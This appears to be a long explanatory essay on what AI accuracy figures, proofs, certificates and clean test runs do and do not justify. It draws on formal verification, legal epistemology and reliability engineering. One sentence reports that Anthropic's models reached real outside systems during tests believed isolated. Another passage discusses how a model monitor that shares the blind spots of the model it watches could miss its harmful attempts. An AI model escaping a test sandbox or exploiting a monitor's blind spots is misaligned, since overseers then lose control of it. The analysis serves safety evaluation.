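| Test suite for code | The program gives the expected result on each test input | Results on all other inputs |
| Robustness certificate for an image | The label stays the same for every image within a stated distance | Whether the label is right |

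A test suite gives a single program an evaluation score. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, so tests can cover almost none of them. A program that fails on a share q of inputs passes n random tests with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so passing 299 random tests supports a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. That rate is again an average over inputs. No fixed number of random tests puts a useful upper limit on every wrong program's chance of passing, because q can be tiny, as in a billing program that fails only on 29 February. A model that has seen the tests may also write code that works only on them.

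Robustness certificates concern small changes to an image. A method that Jeremy Cohen and colleagues published in 2019 adds random noise to the image many times and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. If that label has probability at least p under noise with standard deviation σ, no change smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter it. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16. The software estimates p by sampling, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, but that chance is limited for each image separately.

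The certificate covers only small changes to the image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, brightening a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels by 0.3% of the full range already moves it a distance of 1.16. The certificate also doesn't show that the label is correct. If the classifier labels a scan of a tumour "healthy", the certificate shows only that it would give very similar scans the same label.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

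Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. Its small core program, the kernel, checks every step, so a reader doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced new results from an internal model, some with Lean code. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the release covered 372 problems. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, reports that about 45% of the papers came with Lean code. The three papers that OpenAI withdrew because of a sign error had no Lean code.

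If a paper has no Lean code, someone who wants to rely on it must read the proof, find an expert who has read it, or use the model's record. The three withdrawals are 0.4% of the release, but this isn't an error rate, because it counts only mistakes found within a day. Even the true error rate would be an average over papers in geometry, computer science, algebra and other fields.

For a paper with a checked proof, the reader needs to know that the Lean statement matches the theorem, that Lean accepts the proof, and that the kernel works. None of this depends on how often the model is right. Lean checks every step, which is a better reason to trust it than the withdrawals are. The withdrawals are poor evidence of Lean's reliability because about 55% of the papers had no Lean code, so a single mistake in a randomly chosen paper would more likely than not have been in one of those.

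But the Lean code that comes with a paper doesn't always check its main theorem. Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and notes that OpenAI never claimed it did. One paper offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean accepted a counterexample to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture from a later release. One counterexample disproves the conjecture, but the papers also state that infinitely many exist, and that claim needs its own proof.

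### Whether the formal statement is the right one

A formal statement can also differ from the intended one in a small detail. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. This version looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mistake is harmless because nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system. A mistake that made the statement too easy to prove, such as including contradictory assumptions, would be worse, because Lean would then accept a proof of a statement that nobody intended.

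Checking the statement can be a lot of work. The company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, using an AI-generated library. About 5,600 lines of that library contain the crucial definitions, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. Xena treats the proof itself as the strongest evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. This argument is sensible, though Lean can't check it.

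Running the check can be hard too. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and Xena's author could compile it only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Most readers will have to rely on someone else's report that the code compiles. Lean's kernel has also had a soundness bug. But every Lean proof relies on the same kernel, and other programs can recheck exported proofs. This makes the kernel much easier to examine than the model that wrote the proofs.

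### A component that passed 3,000 tests

A proof can also cover a component's behaviour on every input. In *Attention at Absolute Zero*, Mohsenvand (2026) trained small networks to work beside a language model. The language model reads sentences such as "Maria Lopez is the mother of Tom Baker", and the small network links these facts to decide whether one person is another's ancestor. The small network works in repeated passes, called loops, and the system takes its answer after a limited number of them.

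One of these networks answered correctly on all 3,000 random test contexts when Mohsenvand let it run until it stopped changing. By the usual calculation, that puts its error rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. But the network needed 2k loops to follow a chain of k statements, so it was still wrong on chains of four or more at the loop where the system takes its answer. Mohsenvand's certificate rejected the network because the proof has to cover the number of loops, which can't be checked by a test that lets the network finish.

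More tests of the same kind would not have revealed the fault. Tests that stopped at the right loop would have, but only for the chain lengths they included. The certificate accepted 23 other networks and established that they answer correctly on contexts of any size, provided the family facts contain no cycles and the question is about two different people.

The proofs assume that the language model has read the sentences correctly. In testing, it read 24,190 of 24,192 sentences correctly. At that rate, if errors are independent and nothing corrects them, a chain of 100 statements has about a 0.8% chance of containing a misread sentence. Although the reasoning after the reading step is proved, the final answer is only as well supported as the model's average accuracy in reading sentences.

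### Checkers that make mistakes

Most proofs and arguments are written in ordinary language, so a person or another model has to check them. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on proofs that human experts had graded. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on correct and flawed proofs, ranged from 76.6% to 87.7%. It also varied with the prompt, and one strict prompt lowered GPT-5.2's by 27.3%. Models sometimes repeated flawed reasoning and approved it, or filled a gap in a proof themselves without reporting an error.

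Suppose a model accepts 88% of correct proofs and 12% of flawed ones. If 5% of the proofs it sees are flawed, about 0.7% of those it accepts are flawed. If half are flawed, that share rises to 12%. The model's 12% acceptance rate for flawed proofs is also an average, not a worst-case bound (a soundness error), so the model might accept every proof with a particular kind of mistake. Newer models may accept fewer flawed proofs, but their rates would still be averages.

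*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) studies verifiers that learn how to check outputs, for tasks such as deciding whether code meets an informal specification. Hammond and Adam-Day would ideally minimise the worst error over all inputs instead of the average error. But developers can measure the worst error only on the examples they have, so a learned verifier doesn't automatically come with a bound like the one for common divisors.

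Human checking can also bound the chance of accepting a wrong output if there is a known limit on how often the checker makes mistakes. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of an organiser who checks randomly chosen requirements of a conference schedule. If one of 20 requirements is broken, each random check has a 1 in 20 chance of finding it, so the organiser needs 59 checks to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. If the organiser makes a mistake in 1% of checks, a perfect schedule passes all 59 only 55% of the time. Checking each requirement once would be better. Random checks are more useful when each has a good chance of exposing an error, as in Freivalds' test. The limit on the checker's mistakes also needs evidence, and a person's past record is an average, just as an evaluation score is.

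### Questions without a checkable answer

An answer can be checkable even when the question is very hard. Amit and colleagues note that interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the input. But somebody has to define the right answer precisely enough for a program to check it. Nobody can do that in advance for a forecast that a defendant will reoffend, and a diagnosis may depend on facts that no test has yet revealed. A doctor could still check parts of the output, such as the arithmetic behind a dose.

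Other questions depend on many human judgements or on a large database. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that no efficient proof system with a single prover can handle all such questions, because the verifier has to check every judgement if the result depends on all of them being right. They construct proofs for special cases, including those where a small share of wrong judgements can't change the result. Suppose the result can be wrong only if at least 1% of the judgements are wrong. If it is wrong, 299 random spot checks have at least a 95% chance of finding a wrong judgement.

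Even for a simple question, there may be only one answer that can be checked quickly. If a model reports that a contract contains a termination clause, it can give the clause number, and the user can read that clause. When the model reports that there is no such clause, no single passage proves it, so the user must read the whole contract or rely on how often the model has been right about similar contracts.

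## Whether a success rate is enough for knowledge or a verdict

A user who can't check an answer has to rely on how often the model is right. Suppose the model is right 99% of the time, and nobody disputes that figure or knows of a better reference class for the answer. A credence of 0.99 would then justify betting on the answer at the right odds. It is less clear that the user knows the answer is correct, or that a court could convict someone because of it.

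Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, discusses a standard example. Of a hundred prisoners in a yard, 99 attack a guard and one refuses to join in. Nothing distinguishes the innocent man from the others. Prosecutors charge one of them, Jones, who is guilty with probability 0.99. Most people think the court should not convict him, although courts do convict on the word of witnesses who are less than 99% reliable. Alfred's case has the same form, since he attended an event that almost nobody had paid for and so probably did not pay either.

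Civil courts are supposed to require only that a claim be more likely true than false, but they too hesitate to rely on statistics alone. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares two lawsuits over an accident caused by a bus. In one, a witness who is right about 70% of the time says that the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company. In the other there is no witness, but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. The probability is the same, yet courts will typically hold the company liable only in the first case. A real case inspired the example. In 1945 Massachusetts's highest court rejected the claim of a driver who had swerved into a parked car because of a bus. She had sued the only company with a bus line on that street.

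The puzzle also arises outside the law. If you hold one of a million lottery tickets, you can be almost certain that it has lost, but most people would say you don't know this until you see the result. If you read the winning number in a newspaper, you do know, even if the chance of a misprint is also one in a million. So the newspaper and the witness seem to provide something other than a higher probability, which the odds don't provide.

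### A causal link to the fact

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, suggests that the missing element is a causal connection. In her example, a taxi causes an accident in a town where one company, whose taxis are all red, owns six of every ten taxis. Neither the company's share of the taxis nor the accident helps to explain the other. But if a witness says the taxi looked red, its being red would explain why it looked that way. Evidence can also concern a cause of the accident, such as a drunken party the company gave its drivers that evening.

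Thomson starts from the fact that when jurors declare someone guilty, other people will act on the verdict and punish the defendant. She thinks it is unjust for jurors to declare guilt if it would be just luck that the verdict was true. To avoid relying on luck, they need a fact that guarantees guilt, and a causal link provides one. Statistics can also provide such a link. If a firm's workforce differs sharply in racial makeup from the local population, an intention to discriminate could explain both the difference and the firm's refusal to hire a particular applicant.

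One objection is that the count of attackers in the prison yard is also causally linked to Jones. If he joined the attack, he raised it from 98 to 99. Thomson could reply that the evidence must depend on something that distinguishes Jones from the other prisoners, and the count would be 99 whichever of them had refused.

A lying witness is a harder case, because the bus has no causal link to the testimony, yet a court with no reason to suspect the lie can still properly rely on the testimony. Thomson allows for this by requiring jurors only to be sufficiently sure that they have a guarantee. But if it is enough in a civil case for jurors to think a guarantee more likely than not, it is hard to see why 99% confidence in the fact itself should be too little. Chiao adds that an innocent person imprisoned because of a mistaken witness is wronged just as much as one imprisoned because of a statistic.

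### What would have happened otherwise

Enoch and his co-authors appeal to sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. If your ticket had won, you would still have believed from the odds that it had lost, but the newspaper would probably have printed your number. Likewise, if the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably have said so, but Blue Bus would still have owned 70% of the buses.

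Smith, in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, uses two cases to argue that sensitive evidence is neither necessary nor sufficient for a verdict. Suppose a witness truthfully reports seeing a Blue Bus bus, but has a grudge against the company and would have blamed it whatever she saw. Her evidence isn't sensitive, but a court that doesn't know about the grudge can accept it. Now suppose that looters take 99 televisions from a shop while one customer pays for a television, and that police stop Joe as he carries one away. If Joe stole his on impulse, he would otherwise have left with nothing, and there would be no evidence against him. The evidence is therefore sensitive, but it seems wrong to convict him merely because 99 of the 100 televisions were stolen.

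Enoch and colleagues accept that bad testimony can be insensitive, but reply that even good statistical evidence is insensitive. This answers the first example but not the second. Smith also points out that a court can't use sensitivity as a test. The evidence against Joe is sensitive if he is guilty and insensitive if he is the one who paid, so the court would have to decide whether he is guilty before it could apply the test.

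Enoch and colleagues don't think courts should value knowledge for its own sake. They think it would be fetishistic to choose for your children a legal system that convicts only on sensitive evidence over one that convicts fewer innocent people. Their legal argument is about incentives. If presence in the yard is enough for a conviction, a prisoner there has less reason to stay out of the attack. Chiao replies that the size of this effect will vary, since many people never think about rules of evidence, and most have moral reasons not to attack anyone.

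The legal scholar Michael Pardo prefers a different condition, safety. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false. Your belief that your ticket has lost isn't safe, because you would have won if a few balls had fallen differently. But safety also depends on facts that a court may not have. Suppose Jones had planned the attack for months and would never have missed it. The belief that he took part is then safe, but if the court knows only that 99 of the 100 prisoners took part, its case against him is no stronger. Enoch and Spectre (2019), in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, also doubt that safety has much value in this setting.

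### Errors that need explaining

Smith's own proposal avoids this problem because it depends only on the evidence before the court. He says that evidence gives normic support to a claim if, given that evidence, the claim would need more explanation if it were false than if it were true. If a witness says that the bus belonged to Blue Bus and it didn't, there must be some explanation, such as a lie, a hallucination or a misleading logo. If the only evidence is that Blue Bus owns 90% of the buses, the bus could just happen to be one of the others. Similarly, some ticket has to win the lottery, and a win for your ticket needs no more explanation than a win for anyone else's.

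Normic support doesn't require a high probability. A witness can be wrong for many reasons, and although any of them would explain the error, the chance that at least one applies may be quite high. Smith therefore suggests that courts could require both normic support and a sufficiently high probability.

DNA evidence is a difficult case for this view. Suppose police search a database for a profile found at a crime scene, and it matches someone with no other known connection to the crime. The chance that an unrelated person would match may be tiny, but such a match could be pure coincidence. Smith's standard would therefore block a conviction on the match alone, however small the chance, although courts have convicted people on little more. He leaves open whether to criticise those convictions or look for another standard. Enoch and colleagues worry more generally that it is unclear what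 makes an error need explaining.

### Lottery ticket or witness

A model's answer can resemble either kind of evidence. Suppose that 99% of a company's contracts contain a termination clause. One system says "yes" to every question about whether a contract has such a clause. Another reads each contract, and is right 99% of the time whether or not there is a clause. Here are the expected results for 100,000 contracts:

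| | Always says "yes" | Reads the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Right when there is a clause | 99,000 of 99,000 | 98,010 of 99,000 |
| Right when there is none | 0 of 1,000 | 990 of 1,000 |
| Overall accuracy | 99% | 99% |

The system that always says "yes" provides only the group rate, like the count in the prison yard. The other system's answer depends on the contract it reads, as a witness's report depends on the bus. A clause in the contract helps cause the "yes", so that answer can meet Thomson's condition. Without the clause, the system would probably have said "no".

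However, an answer that responds to its input can still be unreliable. The reading system answers "no" 1,980 times, and 990 of those answers are wrong because so many contracts contain clauses it can misread. Only the correct answers can be sensitive, and the user can't tell which ones are correct. A "yes" from the same system is wrong only about one time in 9,800.

Users can partly test for safety by running the model again or rewording the question. If the answer changes, the model could easily have given a wrong one. If it doesn't, the model may still be making the same mistake every time.

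Normic support depends on how an error would arise. If the system that always says "yes" is wrong, the contract is one of the 1%. If the reading system misses a clause, there is probably a reason, such as an unusual heading. But if a model samples its answers and gives the wrong one in 1% of runs, an error could be an unlucky draw. On Smith's account, the sampled answer would be more like a lottery ticket than an answer from an equally accurate model without sampling would be. It seems odd that this difference should matter so much to someone deciding whether to rely on the answer.

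Chiao suggests that language models lack the right causal connection to the facts. When asked who first walked on the Moon, a model answers "Neil Armstrong" because those words are the most likely to follow, given its training data. But that data came from newspaper reports and books that were written because Armstrong walked on the Moon. People born later also know about the walk through a chain of reports, so the model's indirect connection to it isn't a good reason to deny that the answer can work like testimony. There is no such chain when a model invents a plausible date of birth for an obscure person.

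An outcome can't have caused a forecast of it, because it hasn't happened yet. *Statistical evidence and algorithmic decision-making* (Holm, 2023) gives the example of a bank that wants to lend only to people who will repay. It argues against relying on an algorithm's prediction alone when that prediction is purely statistical evidence.

So a 99% success rate doesn't show whether an answer is more like a lottery ticket or a witness's report. To find out, evaluators could test a model on pairs of contracts that differ only in whether they contain the clause. The system that always says "yes" would get exactly one contract in each pair right.

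### Accuracy and the particular case

Chiao asks whether people have good reason to object even to fair, transparent and accurate algorithms in court. Chiao's article sets two ideas against each other. The "Anodyne Thought" is that we always have some reason to want accurate verdicts, although other values may outweigh that reason. The "Powerful Intuition" is that proving a claim about a large group of similar people is very different from proving it about one particular member.

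Chiao compares two bail decisions. In one, a judge follows an algorithm that weighs the defendant's age, sex and alleged crime. In the other, a judge considers those facts along with the defendant's manner in court, criminal record, work history and drug use. Both rely on generalizations about what people like the defendant tend to do. The main difference is that somebody has tested the algorithm's generalizations, while the judge's come from personal experience. Even eyewitness testimony depends on the generalization that people can generally recognise, remember and report what they see.

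This is a good reply to anyone who objects to generalizations as such. But an eyewitness's report depends on what Jones did in the yard, and the proportion of attackers doesn't single him out. The bail comparison doesn't test that difference, because neither the algorithm nor the judge can observe what the defendant will do if released. Bail is also about risk, so a probability is part of what the court has to decide.

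Chiao also proposes judging a method of reaching verdicts by its errors over many cases. If the court convicts all hundred prisoners, it makes one mistake, and if it acquits them all, it makes 99. Which is better depends on how much worse a false conviction is than a false acquittal. A demand for individual proof can do harm too. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a man sentenced to death offered statistics to show that Georgia imposed the death penalty more often when the victim was white. The US Supreme Court rejected his claim 5–4 because he had not shown that anyone had discriminated against him in particular.

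Chiao concludes that the Powerful Intuition isn't enough to reject the Anodyne Thought, and that courts should become more willing to use algorithms as concerns about bias and opacity fade. This conclusion is reasonable but modest, because other values can outweigh accuracy, so someone can accept the Anodyne Thought and still refuse to convict Jones. *The Specific Evidence Rule* argues that requiring evidence about the individual is a political decision that reflects values such as personal autonomy.

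*On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making* (Bex and Prakken, 2021) considers programs that predict how a judge would decide a case. Judges know much more about a case than the program's prediction, so they can't simply adopt the program's success rate as the probability that its prediction is right in that case. Bex and Prakken conclude that only the legal reasons behind a prediction should matter to the judge. That may go too far, since a surprising prediction from an accurate program could at least be a reason to reread the file.

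### Risk scores at sentencing

The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a group-based score in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting that he denied taking part in. A commercial program called COMPAS rated him at high risk of reoffending, and the judge mentioned this when ruling out probation and sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to an individualized sentence because it relied on data about groups.

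The court upheld the sentence but restricted the use of such scores. Judges may consider them when deciding whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison, whether someone can be safely supervised in the community, and what conditions to set. Judges may not use scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and a score may not be the determining factor in deciding whether supervision would be safe. Reports that include a score must warn judges that it identifies groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual.

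The court could therefore accept the score because the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But this rule is hard to apply to a close case. When the other evidence is evenly balanced, a score that tips the decision has determined the outcome. Yet there is little point in consulting a score that never tips a decision.

The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017. That year, a Kansas appeals court ruled in *State v. Walls* that a defendant was entitled to see the full risk assessment used to set the terms of his probation. In 2018, the Iowa Supreme Court left the constitutional question open in two cases because the defendants had not raised it at sentencing. Canada's Supreme Court ruled the same year, in *Ewert v. Canada*, that the prison service had broken its legal duty by using risk tools on Indigenous prisoners without checking that the tools were accurate for them.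 The dispute was about the reference class, since a good record with other prisoners did not establish that the tools worked for Jeffrey Ewert, who is Métis.

### Trusting a dependable process

Reliabilism is more favourable to success rates. In the philosopher Alvin Goldman's 1979 version, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People can be justified in believing their eyes without knowing how vision works. By the same reasoning, a model that is right 99% of the time could justify belief in its answers even if nobody understands how it produces them.

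But inferring from the odds that a lottery ticket has lost is also a very reliable process. A reliabilist could say that this belief is justified but isn't knowledge, because knowledge also requires something else, such as safety. Justified belief may be enough for many purposes. A user choosing a restaurant doesn't need to know that the model's recommendation is right.

It is also unclear which process produced a given answer. In the example of 950 correct answers out of 1,000, the same answer can come from three processes with different success rates: "asking the model" (95%), "asking it an unusual question" (59%), and "accepting a confident answer to an unusual question" (90%). Philosophers call this the generality problem, and for a model's outputs it is the same as the reference class problem.

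In *Reliability in Machine Learning*, Grote, Genin and Sullivan describe Stefan Buijsman's proposal to measure reliability over a local range of similar circumstances. The range has to be large enough to show that the connection between this input and this output isn't accidental, so it can't contain only the one case. But somebody still has to decide which inputs are similar.

Grote and colleagues also explain why a test score may not measure a process's reliability. Developers may have used the test cases to choose the model. If they try a hundred models that are each 95% accurate and make independent errors, the best will typically score over 96.5% on 1,000 cases. The score also applies only while new cases come from the same distribution. As the virus that causes COVID-19 mutated, many of its early symptoms became less useful for predicting infection, so a diagnostic model could become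 unreliable without changing. If a model was trained on much of the internet, it may also be unclear which test questions were in its training data.

Proponents of computational reliabilism ask for more than a score. They look for formal checks and benchmark results, tests under varied conditions, a history of successful use, and expert judgement. Grote and colleagues object that the last two presuppose settled standards for using a model. In criminal justice, for example, people still disagree about how much weight judges should give to risk scores.

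Rathkopf (2025), in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, agrees that a track record alone is a precarious basis for trust, especially in new settings. He is most concerned about what he calls corrosive hallucinations, which are errors that would change a scientist's conclusions and that nobody knows how to anticipate. A model with a 1% error rate could be quite safe to use if researchers knew where its errors were likely to occur, but much less safe otherwise.

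Rathkopf's main example is AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. It can produce plausible but false structure in parts of a protein that have no fixed shape. Its developers reduce such errors by penalising physically impossible structures during training, and the program gives a confidence score for each part of a prediction. Predictions with high scores have agreed well with later experiments. Rathkopf concludes that scientists can treat these predictions as serious candidates for belief, because the reliable process is the whole workflow, including the screening by confidence score.

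This is a better answer to the generality problem than "asking the model", because it picks out a process that researchers have designed and tested. The confidence score still only places a prediction in a class with a known success rate, so it doesn't guarantee that the prediction is right. But a biologist can usually test an important prediction in the laboratory before relying on it. A judge who imprisons someone because of a high risk score can't find out whether that person would have reoffended if released.

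## Safety claims that can be defended for one decision

An evaluation score is an average, so a reader may still want to know what a developer could truthfully promise about the next output. Engineers who assess software for power stations and aircraft have long faced this question, and they insist on exact wording. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) applies their approach to an imaginary chatbot that answers billing questions. The company accepts a version of the chatbot only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of billing disputes will end in a serious failure, such as wrong advice or a leak of private account details. Unlike a score of 95%, this claim specifies a confidence level and the failures, customers and period it covers, and it lapses if the service changes too much.

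### Five kinds of claim

The table words five kinds of claim for a user with one output. The three rates come from the example of 1,000 test questions.

| Kind of claim | Exact wording | Assumptions | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate for a policy | "If we accept every answer from this version, at most 6.4% will be wrong, with 95% confidence." | The test questions are a fair sample of ours, the grading is right, and the model stays the same | An error rate clearly above 6.4% in use |
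| Rate for a named group | "On unusual questions, at most 51% of answers will be wrong, with 95% confidence." | The same within the group, and we can tell which questions belong to it | An error rate clearly above 51% on unusual questions |
| Rate for outputs that pass a filter | "Of the answers labelled 'confident', at most 2% will be wrong, with 95% confidence." | The same for confident answers, and nobody selects among them further | An error rate clearly above 2% among confident answers |
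| Certificate for this output | "53 is the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, because it passed both checks." | The checks are sound, the program runs them correctly, and these are the numbers we meant | One wrong answer that passes |
| Limit on harm | "Even if this agent orders the wrong product, we lose at most $200." | The card's limit covers every way the agent could cost us money | One loss above $200 |

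A single wrong answer doesn't refute any of the three rates, because they all allow for errors. A user with one output therefore can't test them and has to rely on someone who has seen many outcomes. The certificate and the limit on harm apply to the case at hand, so one counterexample would refute them.

### Several rates from one screening trial

A large medical trial shows what claims a rate measured for a policy can support. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 Swedish women randomly assigned to two kinds of breast screening. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists should read it and helped them look for cancers.

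Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers (95% interval 76.4% to 84.2%), compared with 73.8% (68.9% to 78.3%) without it. In both groups, the remaining cancers came to light between screenings. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer. Because the women were randomly assigned to a method, the two groups are comparable, and the result supports the policy claim that a screening programme like this one will find a larger share of cancers if it uses the AI.

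In the trial, screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, but that isn't the chance that a particular woman's result is right. The published rates imply that about 8 in every 1,000 women in the AI group had cancer. Screening found 6.4 of these, missed about 1.6, and raised about 15 false alarms. A woman whose mammogram was flagged therefore had about a 30% chance of having cancer, compared with about 1.6 in 1,000 for a woman whose mammogram was clear.

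These rates are calculated only among outputs with a given result. The risk after a clear result is low mostly because cancer is rare. A machine that cleared everyone would be right about 99.2% of the time. A clear result lowered the estimated risk from about 8 in 1,000 to 1.6 in 1,000.

Some women can also use a detection rate specific to their group. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that among women with extremely dense breasts, screening detected 71.1% of cancers with AI and 60% without. For a woman in this group, 71.1% is more relevant than the overall 80.5%, although it is based on fewer cancers. If a tenth of the roughly 420 cancers in the AI group were in women like her, the 95% interval would run from about 56% to 83%. Gommers and colleagues also found that AI improved detection of invasive cancers but not of in-situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. A woman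 can't use that distinction to interpret her result, because she would already need to know which kind of cancer she had.

The trial mainly tested whether AI would increase the number of cancers that appear between screenings. These occurred in 1.55 of every 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the top of the interval is an 18% increase. They can therefore claim that AI was not unacceptably worse by this measure, but not that it was better, because the interval includes 1.

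The claim also applies to a particular version of the software, 1.7, which the trial used to send mammograms with the highest score, 10, to two radiologists. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, version 2.1 gave that score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found in a group of Norwegian women, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. The newer version might therefore do better in the same programme, but it would send different mammograms to a second reader, which the trial didn't test.

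### Limiting the damage

When an output has no certificate, the user can sometimes limit the harm a wrong answer can do. If an agent shops with a card that has a total spending limit of $200, the card's owner can lose at most $200 through it, whether the agent is wrong 1% or 50% of the time. A trial period, a read-only account or a rule that a person must approve each deletion also limits the harm.

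A limit on an agent, such as a $200 cap on its payment card, covers only the harms it was designed for. The cap does not stop the agent from giving the owner's address to a fraudulent shop. Small losses can also add up, so a company that gives 1,000 agents such cards could lose $200,000. The limit must also actually be in place. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its models had reached real outside systems during tests that the testers wrongly believed were isolated.

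### What a run without failures shows

Developers often support a safety claim by reporting many tests and no failures. Suppose that each test fails with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of n tests without a failure is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

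If a system passes 1,000 tests without a failure, its developer can claim that its failure rate is below about 0.3%, because a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. To support a claim that the rate is below one in a million in the same way, the developer needs about 3 million tests without a failure.

Zhao's imaginary company would need 119 conversations without a serious failure to meet its 2.5% limit, or 188 if it allows for one failure. It has to choose the number of conversations in advance, because a company that keeps testing until the figures look good will eventually pass by luck. Even a fairly good service, with a true failure rate of 1%, has only about a 30% chance of getting through 119 conversations without a serious failure.

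The user wants a probability for the next case. The earlier formula (k + 1)/(n + 2), known as Laplace's rule, can count failures instead of successes. After n clean tests k is 0, so the next case fails with probability

1/(n + 2)

For 1,000 clean tests this is about 0.1%, a third of the earlier figure. The two numbers are compatible because 0.1% is a best estimate for the next case, while 0.3% is a cautious upper limit on the long-run rate. Someone betting on a single output could use 0.1%, but a regulator who must not underestimate the rate should use 0.3%.

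Both figures depend on the tests being independent. If the 1,000 tests are really 100 situations, each reworded ten times with the same result, the limit rises to about 3%. The limit also rises, to 0.6%, if the 1,000 tests show no failures but the grader misses half of all failures.

### Very high reliability

Regulators want catastrophic failures of critical aircraft systems to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. In the early 1990s, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that nobody could establish such a rate for software by testing it. By the formula above, the test would have to run for 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take about 340,000 years with one copy of the software or 34 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

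An alternative is to combine several less reliable safeguards. Suppose a model tries to do something harmful once in 1,000 tasks, and a monitor misses one harmful attempt in 1,000. If these failures are independent, harm gets past the monitor once in a million tasks. But if the monitor is a similar model with the same blind spots, it could miss nearly every attempt, and the rate would be close to one in 1,000. Butler and Finelli made this objection to systems that run several separately written programs. Testing can't establish that the programs fail independently at such low rates, because measuring how often they fail together takes as many tests as measuring the whole system's failure rate.

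Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by asking how long a good record is likely to continue. If every failure rate was equally plausible at the start, then after n clean cases the probability that the next m are also clean is

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

A system that has worked for a given time, say 1,000 hours, has roughly an even chance of working for that long again. Anyone confident that it will work for a million hours needs strong reasons beyond the test record. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that a system might be that reliable, but doubted that anyone could demonstrate it in advance. They examined other evidence, such as formal proofs and the quality of the development process, and thought it could support only a modestly stronger claim.

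### Failures that appear only at scale

A failure rate of one in a million would be negligible for most individual decisions. But a service with that rate will fail about 1,000 times if it answers a billion questions. A user and the developer can therefore agree on the failure rate and reasonably disagree about whether it is low enough.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to estimate such rates without millions of tests. They start with the probability that each test prompt produces a harmful output, then extend the trend among the ten riskiest prompts to larger numbers of prompts. For example, suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a one in 100 million chance (10⁻⁸) of producing the harmful output, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). The exponent has halved with a tenfold increase in prompts. If that pattern continues,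 the riskiest prompt in 10,000 has a 1% chance and the riskiest in 100,000 has a 10% chance.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to predict the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. This is accurate enough to help a developer decide whether to add safeguards, but a factor of ten is a large error for anyone who needs to state a rate. They also assume that users' prompts after release come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

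Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the risk for a single prompt. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from this altered version, and then correct for the alteration. The estimate from k samples is

(1/k) Σ h(yᵢ) × p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ)

Here h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, and p and q are the probabilities that the original and altered models give to the answer yᵢ. If half of the altered model's answers are harmful, and the original model was 5,000 times less likely to give each of those, the estimate is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing.

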